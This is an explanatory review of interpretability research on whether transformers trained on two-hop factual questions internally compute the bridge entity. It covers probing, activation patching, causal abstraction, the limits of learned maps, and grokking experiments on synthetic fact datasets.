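# Whether trained networks compute intermediate values when learning composed functions

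## What does it mean for a network to compute an intermediate value?

A composed function f(g(x)) applies g to the input x, then applies f to the intermediate value g(x). Many ordinary questions have this form because they join two facts through something unnamed. Researchers who train neural networks on such functions can easily check the final answer. It is harder to establish whether the network computed g(x) along the way, partly because it is hard to say what "computed" means.

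In the question "Who is the spouse of the performer of Imagine?", x is the song "Imagine", g maps a song to its performer, and f maps a person to their spouse. The intermediate value is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) uses this example in a study of language models and calls John Lennon the bridge entity. A single fact, which many papers call an atomic fact, is one stored link, such as "the performer of Imagine is John Lennon". A two-hop question joins two single facts through an unstated value. Here the first hop goes from the song to Lennon and the second goes from Lennon to Ono. Some papers use the letters differently. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) writes g(f(x)), so its f is the performer step and its g is the spouse step.

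### Inside a transformer

The networks are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A lookup table turns each token into a vector, called its embedding, and a stack of layers then revises these vectors. The vector at one layer and one token position is called a hidden state. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a running sum, because each layer adds its output to the embedding and the outputs of earlier layers. After the last layer, an output layer scores every token in the vocabulary, and the highest-scoring token is normally the answer.

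Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part. Attention moves information between positions, and in a language model only from earlier tokens to later ones. In the prompt "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", the hidden state at "Imagine" can therefore draw on "performer" and has all the information needed for the first hop, which is to identify the performer. The model has to produce the answer later, at "is".

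The feed-forward part works on one position at a time, and most factual knowledge seems to sit in its weights. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) sets out the usual reading of it as a memory. For a hidden state h, leaving out constant terms, the output is

FF(h) = φ(h·k₁)v₁ + φ(h·k₂)v₂ + …

Each k is a key, a pattern that h matches more or less well. The function φ lets strong matches through and damps weak ones, and each v is the vector that the layer adds when its key matches. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example in which one strong weight links a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature to an "in San Francisco" feature. Real networks store more than one fact per unit. *MLPs are Hebbians* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines a fact as stored if the layer's output, given the key, has a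 larger dot product with the right value than with any other value.

That definition leaves room for a problem with two-hop questions, where the second lookup has to use the first lookup's output as its key. Garcia and colleagues inserted a fact-storing layer into a small transformer and tested it on single facts. Recall lagged behind storage until the right value outscored the others by a clear margin, because attention delivers the key with some noise. A second hop depends on a key the network has to build itself, so it may well need at least as large a margin.

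To produce one token, the network runs through its layers once, in a fixed order, which is called a forward pass. Each layer usually has its own weights, so one layer can't look up a fact stored only in another. Suppose a model has 32 layers and stores the link from Lennon to Ono only in layer 5, but doesn't compute "John Lennon" until layer 12. It then can't use the link during the rest of that pass. A model that writes out its reasoning first, in a chain of thought, doesn't have this limit, because each written token starts a new pass and "John Lennon" becomes part of the input. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang et al., 2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, calls depth the primary bottleneck for reasoning that a model doesn't write out.

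### Three procedures with one answer

A network can get from "Imagine" to Yoko Ono in at least three ways. One is step-by-step computation, in which the network forms g(x), here John Lennon, internally and uses it in later computation. For example, earlier layers might add a representation of Lennon to the hidden state at "Imagine". Attention would carry it to the end of the prompt, and later layers would look up his spouse.

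As Biran and colleagues point out, a model could skip Lennon by treating "spouse of the performer of" as one relation and storing Yoko Ono under it directly. But storing every composed answer takes more space than computing answers step by step. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on an artificial world. One version had 2,000 entities with 20 single facts each, which makes 40,000 single facts and 800,000 possible two-hop questions. A full table needs an entry for each fact and each question, or 840,000 entries. Step-by-step computation needs at most two copies of the single facts, or 80,000 entries, with one copy in the lower layers for the first hop and one in the upper layers for the second.

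The remaining procedure approximates the answer in one step. If the vectors for inputs and answers happen to be aligned, adding one fixed vector to the embedding of x can give a vector close to the answer's vector in the output layer, without looking up g(x). Papers call any procedure that does not depend on g(x) a shortcut. Shortcuts therefore include using the table, adding a fixed vector, and guessing from frequency.

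These procedures can give different answers for combinations missing from the training data. Suppose the data include the facts that John Lennon performed "Jealous Guy" and that Yoko Ono was his spouse, but not the two-hop question about that song. Step-by-step computation gives Yoko Ono, provided the second fact is stored in a layer that runs after the first hop has finished. The table has no entry for the question, so the network can only guess. The fixed shift gives the right answer if the embedding of "Jealous Guy" lies near that of "Imagine", as it may well do because the songs share a performer, and a wrong answer otherwise.

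The distinction between table lookup and step-by-step computation is less sharp than the names suggest, because an embedding that groups songs by performer already contains some information about the performer. A network could also use both methods, storing the answers for famous songs and computing those for obscure ones step by step.

### Present, decodable, used, reused

"The network represents John Lennon" can mean four things, and evidence for one of them often passes for evidence of another.

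The weakest claim is that the intermediate value is present in the hidden states. This is nearly always true and almost uninformative. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that, under standard conditions and with probability one, two different prompts never give a transformer the same final hidden state at the last token. They also found no collisions in billions of comparisons on six language models. The hidden state therefore identifies the prompt, and if the prompt mentions "Imagine", anyone who knows who performed the song can get from the hidden state to John Lennon. The theorem also covers randomly initialised networks, so in this sense John Lennon is present in the hidden states of an untrained network too.

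*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) makes the same point in terms of mutual information, which measures how much one variable tells about another. Processing a sentence cannot add information about one of its properties. Under a mild assumption, the network's vectors don't lose any either, so they contain exactly as much information about the property as the sentence does. But the network can change how easily a later layer extracts that information.

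A stronger claim is that the intermediate value is decodable, meaning that a simple method can extract it from the network's hidden states. The method might be a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on hidden states) or the logit lens, which applies the network's own output layer to earlier hidden states. The method must be simple because a powerful one could learn the map from songs to performers by itself, and would then succeed on any network. Failure to decode the value is only weak evidence that it is absent. Biran and colleagues found early hidden states that encoded the bridge entity even though its name was not among the top tokens when they applied the output layer.

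Decoding also doesn't show whether the output depends on the intermediate value. In a two-hop experiment in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), the bridge entity had a high probability under the logit lens by layer 5. The paper only conjectures that this hidden state holds something the model needs for its reasoning. Earlier results from Wang and colleagues support this caution. In their transformers, the bridge entity could be decoded from the middle layer as soon as the network had fitted its training data, but replacing that hidden state with one from another input hardly affected the answer at first. The replacement strongly affected the answer only after much longer training, though decoding alone would have given the same result at both times.

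Reusing the same representation across questions is a stronger condition than depending on an intermediate value in one question. For example, John Lennon is both the performer of "Imagine" and the father of Sean Lennon. A network might use one representation of him to find the spouse of the song's performer and an unrelated one to find the spouse of Sean's father, with a separate copy of the spouse fact for each. Both answers would depend on an intermediate value, but nothing inside the network would correspond to John Lennon in general. A shared representation would let the network connect a newly learned song at once to everything it has stored about the performer.

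*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses three conditions for a representation. It must carry information about what it represents, the system must use that information, and it must be possible for the representation to be wrong. The mere presence of information does not meet the last condition, because if an observer recovers the prompt and looks up the performer, any mistake is the observer's. A network that holds its own value for the performer can have the wrong one. For example, if "Imagine" produces the state for David Bowie, whose spouse was Iman, the network should then answer "Iman".

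### A decomposition is not unique

So far "John Lennon" has sounded like a definite thing to look for. The mathematics is less obliging. Let p be any invertible relabelling of the possible intermediate values, for instance one that gives every person a number and makes John Lennon 417. Then

f(g(x)) = (f∘p⁻¹)((p∘g)(x)).

On the right-hand side, the first step maps "Imagine" to 417 and the second maps 417 to Yoko Ono. The relabelling cancels, so both versions give the same output for every input, and no number of questions can show which one a network uses. A network may represent g(x) in a code that doesn't resemble any word.

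Transformers literally have this freedom. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) took a trained model with a slightly altered normalisation step and applied a random rotation to its hidden states. They rotated every weight matrix that reads from or writes to those states to match. All the internal coordinates changed, but the model's performance barely changed. The logit lens would still work after this rotation, because the output layer rotates too. It could fail if the model used a private code, since a layer can write into a part of the hidden state that only certain other layers read, as Elhage and colleagues noted in the 2021 framework. The layers that store spouses could then decode 417 even if the output layer could not.

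Besides relabelling the intermediate values, there are other ways to split the same function into two steps. The first step can compute all of f∘g and the second can do nothing, so even a plain lookup table counts as a composition. Some tasks also allow the steps to be done in another order. Khandelwal and Pavlick asked models to turn "bogus" into "auténtico" by way of the antonym "authentic", but a network could instead translate "bogus" first and then find the antonym in Spanish.

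Examining a network's internal states does not by itself settle which intermediate values it computes. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to check every possible location for an algorithm's steps. They tested two incompatible algorithms, and each matched the internal states perfectly in more than one place.

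Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved a more general result in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. If the researcher may use any invertible code, however complicated, then under fairly weak assumptions every network matches every algorithm. One of those assumptions is that different inputs give different hidden states, the same property that makes presence trivial. They also tested language models with random weights, using a task about which of two people in a sentence receives an object. Swapping internal states always changed the output as the hypothesised algorithm predicted. Untrained models cannot do the task, so the apparent algorithm must have come from the code.

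A claim that a network computes g(x) therefore needs a limit on the codes it allows. Most researchers allow only linear codes, because a later layer can read them easily. This is a reasonable working rule, but networks aren't guaranteed to follow it. Geiger and colleagues accept even the contorted matches as implementations in a minimal sense, but don't think they explain much. They think a good account uses codes native to the system and predicts what it will do on untried inputs. By that standard, a code for John Lennon fitted on a hundred songs is a good account only if it also predicts the network's behavior on other songs.

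Correct answers are weaker evidence than any of this, because all three procedures return Yoko Ono for "Imagine". Khandelwal and Pavlick found that language models answer two-hop questions correctly both with and without a detectable trace of the intermediate value. Correct answers on new combinations are some evidence against a stored table, but only if researchers know exactly what the training data contained. That is easy for a small transformer trained on artificial facts and close to impossible for a model trained on much of the web, where many pages must mention "Jealous Guy" and Yoko Ono together. Even when a combination is certainly new, a lucky arrangement of embeddings may produce the right answer. Wrong answers are no easier to interpret, since a network that has correctly arrived at John Lennon will still miss Yoko Ono if the fact about his marriage is stored in a layer it has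 already passed.

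## Which tests can show that a network holds and uses the intermediate value?

The easiest test to run uses only the network's answers, although correct answers prove little by themselves. A researcher invents a set of single facts, builds the two-hop questions they allow, trains a network on all the facts and some of the questions, and then tests it on the rest. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) used 500 invented entities joined by 20 relations, such as "instructor" and "teacher", which allowed 40,000 two-hop questions. They trained on half of these questions and drew 3,000 test questions from the other half. Each answer had 100 candidates, so guessing at random would score 1%.

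A high score on held-out combinations rules out a stored table of composed answers, but not one-step approximation or guessing from frequency. If Yoko Ono is the answer to a third of the questions about "the spouse of the performer of" a song, a network that always answers Yoko Ono gets a third of them right. A baseline given the relations but not the song measures how well such guessing works. Parts of a test question can also appear in the training data. When Yao and colleagues trained on short questions before longer ones, they built test sets in which no short training question formed part of a longer test question.

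### Reading hidden states

The logit lens and the linear probe look for g(x) in a hidden state without changing it. At the end of a normal pass, the network normalises the last hidden state and multiplies it by an output matrix U, which gives every token a score. The logit lens does this early. For a hidden state h at some layer and position, it computes

scores = U · norm(h)

and the researcher checks whether "John" comes out at or near the top. The lens has no parameters of its own to train, so nobody can accidentally teach it which performer goes with which song. But it reads single tokens, and "John" begins many names. It also assumes that a middle layer writes in the same code as the last one.

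In *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025) relaxed that assumption in one version of the test. They moved the hidden state into an unrelated question, ran the remaining layers, and then applied the output layer. This lets the later layers convert a representation that the output layer can't decode. But those layers might also finish a first hop that was only partly computed in the original state, so success in this version is weaker evidence about when the value appeared.

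A linear probe learns its own way of reading. The researcher freezes the network, collects hidden states for which g(x) is known, and fits a matrix W and a vector b so that

probabilities = softmax(Wh + b)

puts most of the probability on the right value. (Softmax turns scores into probabilities that add up to one.) Yao and colleagues trained separate probes for each hop across all layers and token positions. They fitted them on 80% of their test questions and scored them on the rest, again with a chance level of 1%.

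Probes can read codes that the logit lens misses, but they also produce false positives, because a powerful probe can memorise who performed each song. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a control for this in 2019. The researcher assigns every song a random performer, trains a second probe on these false labels, and subtracts:

selectivity = accuracy on true labels − accuracy on random labels

A probe that scores 95% on the true performers and 90% on randomly assigned ones has mostly memorised songs. This control works only if the same songs appear in the probe's training and test prompts, because no probe can predict a random label for a new song. Alternatively, the researcher can test the probe on songs left out of its training data. The probe then succeeds only if the network's representations of songs by the same performer already have something in common.

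Running the same probe on an untrained copy of the network is another useful control. Untrained hidden states still identify the prompt, so any accuracy the probe reaches on them does not come from what the network has learned.

None of these controls shows that the network uses the value. Ye and colleagues could decode bridge entities from networks that couldn't yet answer new combinations. Lennon may well be decodable from the hidden state at "Imagine" even when the question is about the song's release year, because the two names often occur together. Reading the same position in a question like this, which doesn't need the performer, would reveal that.

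### Replacing hidden states

To find out whether the output depends on a hidden state, researchers change the state. In activation patching they run the network on one question, run it on a second, copy a hidden state from the second run into the same layer and position of the first, and let the later layers continue. Yao and colleagues measured the effect as

effect = P(clean) − P(patched)

where P is the probability of the first question's correct answer. If the patch cuts the probability of Yoko Ono from 0.9 to 0.2, the effect is 0.7. Many researchers patch in the other direction, copying a state from the clean run into a corrupted one to see how much of the original behaviour returns. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, gives the usual normalised score:

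recovery = (s(patched) − s(corrupted)) / (s(clean) − s(corrupted))

Here s could be the margin by which "Yoko Ono" outscores a rival answer. Asiaee limits the result to between 0 (no recovery) and 1 (full recovery). This hides patches that make the output worse, so it helps to look at the raw scores too.

A large effect shows that the network used the state, but not what the state contained. Replacing the state at "Imagine" removes any information about Lennon, but it also removes information about the song and perhaps about Yoko Ono. Any large enough change can ruin an answer, so researchers also patch in random noise of about the same size. If noise lowers the answer's probability as much as a state from another question does, the drop may be due to damage alone.

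In their four-hop experiments, Yao and colleagues narrowed the possibilities by choosing a second question that had a different entity at one hop and the same entities at all the others, including the final answer. A two-hop version for "Imagine" would need a performer other than Lennon who was also married to Yoko Ono, such as her first husband, the pianist and composer Toshi Ichiyanagi. Such pairs of questions are easy to find in artificial worlds.

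Cross-query patching makes a more specific prediction. Write the source question as f₁(g₁(x₁)) and the target question as f₂(g₂(x₂)). Ye and colleagues copied a hidden state from the source to the target and counted a success only if the output was exactly

f₂(g₁(x₁))

which is the target's second hop applied to the source's intermediate value. Normally this answer is correct for neither question, and a network that was merely damaged would hardly ever produce it. The success rate over many pairs, at each layer and position, gives a map of where the value can be moved.

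### Lennon's mother

Suppose the source prompt is "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" and the target is "The mother of the performer of Superstition is". The researcher saves the hidden state at "Imagine" in a middle layer, inserts it at "Superstition" in the same layer, and reads the answer.

| Output | What it indicates |
|---|---|
| Julia Lennon, John Lennon's mother | The state supplied Lennon as the intermediate value, and the later layers looked up his mother |
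| Yoko Ono | The state already held the source question's final answer |
| Lula Mae Hardaway, Stevie Wonder's mother | The later layers ignored the inserted state |
| Someone else, or nonsense | The patch probably damaged the computation |

The two prompts need different second relations, because if both used "spouse", the expected output would be Yoko Ono whether the state held Lennon or Yoko Ono.

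The choice of layer matters as much. Before the first layer, the state at "Imagine" is little more than the word's embedding, so inserting it amounts to typing "Imagine" in place of "Superstition". The network would then answer with Lennon's mother even if it looked up the answer in a stored table. A successful insertion in an early layer is therefore not evidence that the network computes an intermediate value.

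Changing the first relation as well removes much of this ambiguity. For example, the state at "Hamlet" in "The spouse of the author of Hamlet is" can be inserted into a prompt asking for the mother of the performer of "Superstition". If the state already holds Shakespeare, the expected output is his mother, Mary Arden. If it holds only the play, the later layers have to look for a performer of Hamlet, who would be some actor. Arden could still appear if the state held the play together with the word "author" and later layers did the lookup, so it helps to compare several layers. Ye and colleagues' method allows different relations at both hops.

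Another check is to patch between questions that share an intermediate value. The state at "Jealous Guy", also by Lennon, should leave the answer as Yoko Ono when inserted into the prompt about "Imagine", and should change the answer to Lennon's mother when inserted into the prompt about "Superstition". If only the state from "Imagine" works, the network may have a representation tied to that song rather than a general one of Lennon. If the patch from "Jealous Guy" makes the answer about "Imagine" wrong, either the site holds something besides the performer or the patching itself disrupts the computation.

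### Intermediate values that the tests miss

The result for Stevie Wonder's mother is the weakest in the table. The network may have spread information about the performer over several positions, such as the tokens of a song title. Patching only one of them would then leave enough information for later layers to use. Attention may also have copied the information to the end of the prompt before the patched layer. Patching several positions together and trying earlier layers can detect both cases.

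The token position where a test can find the intermediate value depends on the word order of the question. Ye and colleagues put the entity first and the two relations after it, and their patches worked mainly in the middle layers at the first relation. Yao and colleagues put the entity last, after the relations. Their probes found all the bridge entities only at the last token before the answer, and patches at earlier tokens had no effect. A researcher who used one study's position in the other would have found nothing.

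The network may also encode the intermediate value in a way that researchers did not think to look for. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) examined how the language model Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model adds 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February, rather than moving six steps around the circle on which it represents months. Inserting part of the state from "6+8=" into a question about months could make it answer February. At the last token of the prompt, probes for the circle found nothing reliable until layers 22 to 25, but patching showed that the result was already there by layer 18. The probes alone would have dated the result several layers too late and missed the intermediate value, 14.

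Deleting part of a hidden state can also give false negatives, because language models can sometimes compensate for a missing component. If the answer stays the same, the network may normally use the deleted part but have a backup.

### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction generalizes these experiments into a definition of what it means for a network to carry out an algorithm. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) proposes it as a theoretical foundation for this kind of research. The algorithm here has three variables: the input X, the intermediate value M = g(X) and the output Y = f(M). An intervention overrides the value of one of them. For example, setting M to Stevie Wonder makes Y his spouse even if X is still "Imagine".

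An interchange intervention sets a variable to the value it would have had on another input. Applied to a network, this is activation patching. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if matching interventions have matching results. In the notation of Geiger and colleagues,

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

L is the network and H the algorithm. The intervention i changes the network, ω(i) is the corresponding change to the algorithm, and τ translates the network's states into values of the algorithm's variables. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this equation alone doesn't determine where in the network each of the algorithm's variables is. A constructive abstraction specifies this by dividing the network's variables into separate blocks, one for each variable of the algorithm plus one for the leftovers, and giving each block a rule for translating its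 states.

The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of patches after which the network gives the answer that the algorithm predicts. Cross-query patching is an interchange intervention in which the block for M is the entire hidden state at one position.

Often the entire state is too much, because it holds other things besides the performer. Nor do networks usually keep a variable in a few units of their own. A method called distributed alignment search therefore learns which directions in the hidden state to swap. Feucht and colleagues used it with the formula

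h = hₒ + R(Rᵀh_c − Rᵀhₒ)

Here hₒ is the original state and h_c is the state from the other prompt. The matrix R picks out a few directions, at most 8 for months. The formula replaces the original state's coordinates along those directions and leaves the rest unchanged. Training adjusts R until the patched network gives the answers that the algorithm predicts. This makes the method powerful but a little suspect, because R is trained to produce the result that the test is supposed to detect.

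### How flexible may the map be?

Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that an unrestricted map can match almost any network to any algorithm, so finding such a match is not evidence that the network uses the algorithm. Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss values that the network stores in some other way, and they have no principled way to decide how much non-linearity to allow. Sutter and colleagues call this problem the non-linear representation dilemma.

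Besides the untrained language models, Sutter and colleagues tested trained ones from the Pythia family on the same task of picking the right name in a sentence. The two smallest never learn the task, but a flexible map could still align the algorithm with them. A model with 410 million parameters begins to learn it around training step 3,000. The most flexible map fitted this model almost perfectly at every step, while the accuracy of linear maps roughly followed the model's own performance. This seems to Sutter and colleagues to favour linear maps, but they say they can't justify the intuition formally.

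In reply, Geiger and colleagues still hold that a good account predicts behavior on new inputs. They argue that using the network's own codes helps with this, and cite experiments in which variables found with linear maps predicted how models would behave on altered versions of a task. As of 2025, they also knew of no pretrained large language model that had been shown to store a causal variable non-linearly, though this may partly be because researchers tend to search with linear maps.

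One of Sutter and colleagues' own experiments supports the reply. Their flexible map failed on the test sentences when those used different names from the training sentences. Their theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but finding it may require knowing every hidden state in advance, which is an extreme form of overfitting. Researchers studying two-hop questions should therefore fit the map on some performers and test it on others.

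Patching through a linear map can also mislead. In *Parasite Features* (2026), Sutter, Yao and colleagues trained a linear map, only slightly more flexible than a rotation, on a deliberately absurd algorithm in which the gender of a sentence's subject decides whether the verb is singular or plural ("the man is", "the woman are"). Models don't follow this rule, but patching through the map changed their verbs as if they did, even on sentences held out from training. The map had joined two unrelated directions, one that separates men from women and one that pushes the model towards a singular or plural verb. With songs, a map might similarly join a direction that separates songs by performer, which the network never uses, to one that changes whose mother the network outputs.

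The second case in *Parasite Features* concerns a more plausible intermediate value, the carried one in two-digit addition, which researchers had seriously proposed. Patching through a learned map changed Llama-3.1-8B's sums by ten, as changing a real carry would. But when Sutter and colleagues deleted the two dimensions that the map had found, accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Deleting two random dimensions left it at 99.1%. They also moved the model's state across the plane of the map's two dimensions and recorded the outputs. For a genuine feature, each prompt's state starts in the region that produces that prompt's output. Here the prompts' states differed along one diagonal of the plane, while the outputs changed along the other.

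Makelov and colleagues had argued in 2024 that patching a few directions can create a similar illusion by combining a direction that has no effect on the output with one that is normally dormant. Wu and colleagues replied that using a direction without effect isn't wrong in itself, because a faithful representation may partly overlap with such directions. Sutter and colleagues treat these illusions as a special case of the problem they describe. They add that a parasitic map doesn't prove that the variable is absent, since the model may store it non-linearly.

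Cross-query patching of entire hidden states avoids much of this trouble because it has no fitted map, but it is less precise because it moves everything in the state together. When a test needs a learned map, researchers can try it on networks whose algorithm is known. Sun and Toneva (2026) did this in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* for their own test, which compares two networks' hidden states to check whether the networks share an algorithm. They wrote six transformers by hand to decide whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two count. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity averaged 0.43 among the sorters and 0.01 between sorters and counters. Researchers could check a patching test for two-hop questions the same way, using one hand-built network that does two lookups and another that stores the composed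 answers.

### How many patches are enough?

A success rate from fifty hand-picked pairs may say little about the next fifty. Asiaee gives a simple bound for scores between 0 and 1. To estimate an average to within ε, with a probability of error of at most δ, it is enough to have

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

independent patches. For a margin of 5 percentage points and 95% confidence, n is 738. For a margin of 1 point it is 18,445. Yao and colleagues averaged their effects over 3,000 questions. Since a difference between two probabilities can run from −1 to 1, the same reasoning gives them a margin of about 5 points, which is ample for telling a large effect from none.

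The bound assumes that the researcher fixes n in advance. People often check results as they come in and stop when they like what they see, which makes the stated confidence too high. Asiaee corrects for this with an interval that stays valid however often someone checks it. The simplest version widens the margin after 738 patches from 5 points to about 11. A version that adapts to how much the scores vary cut the number of patches needed by a factor of 10 to 30 in Asiaee's experiments.

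Searching for the best site further increases the number of patches needed. With 32 layers and 10 positions there are 320 sites, and the best of them will look good partly by luck. Dividing δ by 320, a standard correction, raises the requirement from 738 patches to 1,892 at each site. Choosing the site with one set of questions and measuring it with another usually takes fewer patches.

Adding more examples doesn't fix a badly chosen sample. Asiaee argues that a claim should name the inputs and interventions it averages over, because changing them changes what the number means. A success rate measured on famous songs applies only to famous songs, and those are the songs for which a language model is most likely to have memorised the composed answers.

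## What do transformers trained from scratch on two-step facts learn?

Much of the research on this question uses the artificial dataset of Wang and colleagues, which has 2,000 entities and 40,000 single facts. Each entity has 20 facts, each with a different relation from a set of 200, and each fact links it to a randomly chosen entity. Every entity and every relation is one token. With real names, a single fact would read "Imagine, performer, John Lennon". A two-hop question would read "Imagine, performer, spouse", and the correct answer would be "Yoko Ono". Guessing rarely works because the links are random and each relation occurs in about 200 facts, so a network that uses only the second relation still has almost 200 candidate answers.

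The network trains on all 40,000 single facts, but its two-hop training questions use only 38,000 of them (95%), called the in-distribution facts. The other 2,000 are the out-of-distribution facts. An in-distribution test question joins two in-distribution facts in a combination missing from the training data. An out-of-distribution test question joins two out-of-distribution facts, which the network has learned only individually.

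About 722,000 of the 800,000 possible two-hop questions join two in-distribution facts. In their main run, Wang and colleagues trained on 273,600 of these, or 7.2 per in-distribution fact. Only about 2,000 questions join two out-of-distribution facts. The remaining 76,000 join one fact of each kind, and the researchers didn't use them for training or testing. The network is a standard GPT-2-style transformer with 8 layers and hidden states of 768 numbers, trained from random weights.

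### Grokking

The network got more than 99% of the training examples right after about 14,000 steps, where a step is one update of the weights on a batch of 512 examples. That is about 23 passes through the data. Up to then, its best accuracy on new in-distribution combinations was only 9.2%, though that is better than guessing. Wang and colleagues kept training, and accuracy on the new combinations rose to nearly 100% after about 50 times as many steps, or more than 1,100 passes. Out-of-distribution accuracy stayed at zero, even after 2 million steps.

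Researchers call this late improvement grokking. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, first reported it in small transformers trained to fill in missing entries of arithmetic tables. When they trained a network on half of the table for division modulo 97, it fitted that half in under 1,000 steps. It showed little sign of generalising before step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to get the other half right. Networks trained on less data took longer to generalise. For a table of combined permutations, with 25–30% of the entries in the training data, removing another 1% increased the median time to generalise by 40–50%.

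A learning curve alone doesn't show what a network has learned to do. Similar curves can have different causes (*Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, 2026), and grokking in general still has no agreed explanation (*Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons*, 2026). In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026), He, Zhang and colleagues found that delayed generalisation on two-hop questions can occur even without a recovered intermediate value.

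### The route through layer 5

To find how the network gets from question to answer, Wang and colleagues used a form of activation patching called causal tracing on 300 training questions. They ran each question as written, then ran it again with one token, such as the first relation, replaced by another of the same type that leads to a different answer. They then copied the state at that token's position, at one layer, from the second run into the first. The causal strength of that layer and position is the share of questions in which the patch changed the network's answer. They repeated this for layers 1 to 7 at all three positions and at many points in training, and also read the states with the logit lens. The network had trained on 9 two-hop questions per in-distribution fact.

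After grokking, the lower layers look up g(x) from the entity and the first relation, and by layer 5 the first relation's position holds g(x). The state at the second relation's position in layer 5 encodes the second relation, and changing the entity or the first relation doesn't affect it. The layers above combine these two states to look up f(g(x)) and leave the answer at the last position. Wang and colleagues call this path the generalising circuit.

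Patching the entity's position at layer 5 has little effect on the answer. So any effect "Imagine" has on the answer has to pass through the single hidden state at "performer" in layer 5.

This state's effect on the answer grew during grokking, although the intermediate value was readable in it throughout. The second relation also became easier to read at its own position in layer 5. Before grokking, the network had presumably begun turning the question into a stored answer by this layer. Afterwards, it kept the second relation unchanged until the intermediate value was ready. Wang and colleagues infer from these changes that the network mostly memorised composed answers at first, and that the second hop formed in the upper layers during grokking.

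The format of the data explains why a memorising network holds an intermediate value it doesn't use. Attention passes information only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the state at "performer" is the same whether or not "spouse" follows. When nothing follows, the network has to output John Lennon from that position, because "Imagine, performer" is one of its single facts. Training on single facts therefore puts the intermediate value at "performer" by the last layer at the latest, whether or not the training data also includes two-hop questions.

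In another version of the experiment, which avoids this problem, Wang and colleagues gave each entity a first name and a last name as separate tokens, with 40 entities sharing each name. To recall a single fact, the model needs only the first name at the relation's position, because it outputs the last name one token later. The second hop, however, needs both names to identify the entity. As grokking went on, a linear probe on the layer 5 state read the last name with increasing accuracy, and perfectly by the end. This is better evidence that two-hop questions shaped what the state contains.

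In their causal tracing, however, Wang and colleagues recorded only whether the answer changed, not whether it became the specific answer that cross-query patching tests for. Replacing a state that merely identified the song and the relation could also change the answer. Since all 300 questions came from the training data, the upper layers could in principle have used such a state to look up a memorised answer.

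The replication in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* largely fills this gap. In a world of the same size, layer 5 again marked the boundary between the hops. The researchers took a two-hop question and replaced the layer 5 state at the first relation with one from a single fact that has a different entity and relation but the same outcome. For example, the state at "father" after "Sean Lennon" would replace the state at "performer" after "Imagine". They also replaced the state at the second relation with one from a question with a different answer, so that the right answer couldn't already be stored there. Early in training the network usually failed after this swap, but its success rate then rose along with its accuracy on new in-distribution combinations. Random noise in place of the state lowered accuracy, so the network wasn't ignoring that position. The two single facts share only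 John Lennon, so the result is hard to explain unless the upper layers use a general representation of him.

### Counting stored facts

A network that already answers every training question correctly has no obvious reason to change its procedure. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, proposed one. With weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, training minimises

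loss = prediction error + (α/2)‖θ‖²

where θ stands for all the network's weights and α sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose two procedures both fit the training data, but one of them gives equally confident answers with smaller weights. Training then gradually favours that one. If it is also slower to learn, the network memorises first and generalises later. The theory made some odd predictions that turned out to be right. For example, a network that has already grokked goes back to memorising, and loses its accuracy on new cases, if it continues training on a much smaller dataset.

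Wang and colleagues applied this idea to two-hop questions by counting the facts that each procedure has to store, as a rough stand-in for the size of the weights. With 9 training questions per in-distribution fact, memorising takes

40,000 + 9 × 38,000 = 382,000

entries, one for each single fact and one for each two-hop training question. Step-by-step computation still takes at most 80,000, because the upper layers need a second copy only of the facts that some training question uses as its second hop.

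The table extends this count to other ratios, and to a world with twice as many entities.

| Entities | Two-hop training questions per in-distribution fact | Two-hop training questions | Entries for memorising | Entries for step-by-step computation, at most | Memorising ÷ step-by-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 3.6 | 136,800 | 176,800 | 80,000 | 2.2 |
| 2,000 | 9 | 342,000 | 382,000 | 80,000 | 4.8 |
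| 2,000 | 18 | 684,000 | 724,000 | 80,000 | 9.1 |
| 4,000 | 9 | 684,000 | 764,000 | 160,000 | 4.8 |

The worlds in the last two rows have the same number of two-hop training questions, but step-by-step computation saves much more storage in the smaller one. Adding questions about the same facts increases the storage needed for memorising but not for step-by-step computation. Adding entities increases both in the same proportion, so it does not further favour switching from memorising to step-by-step computation.

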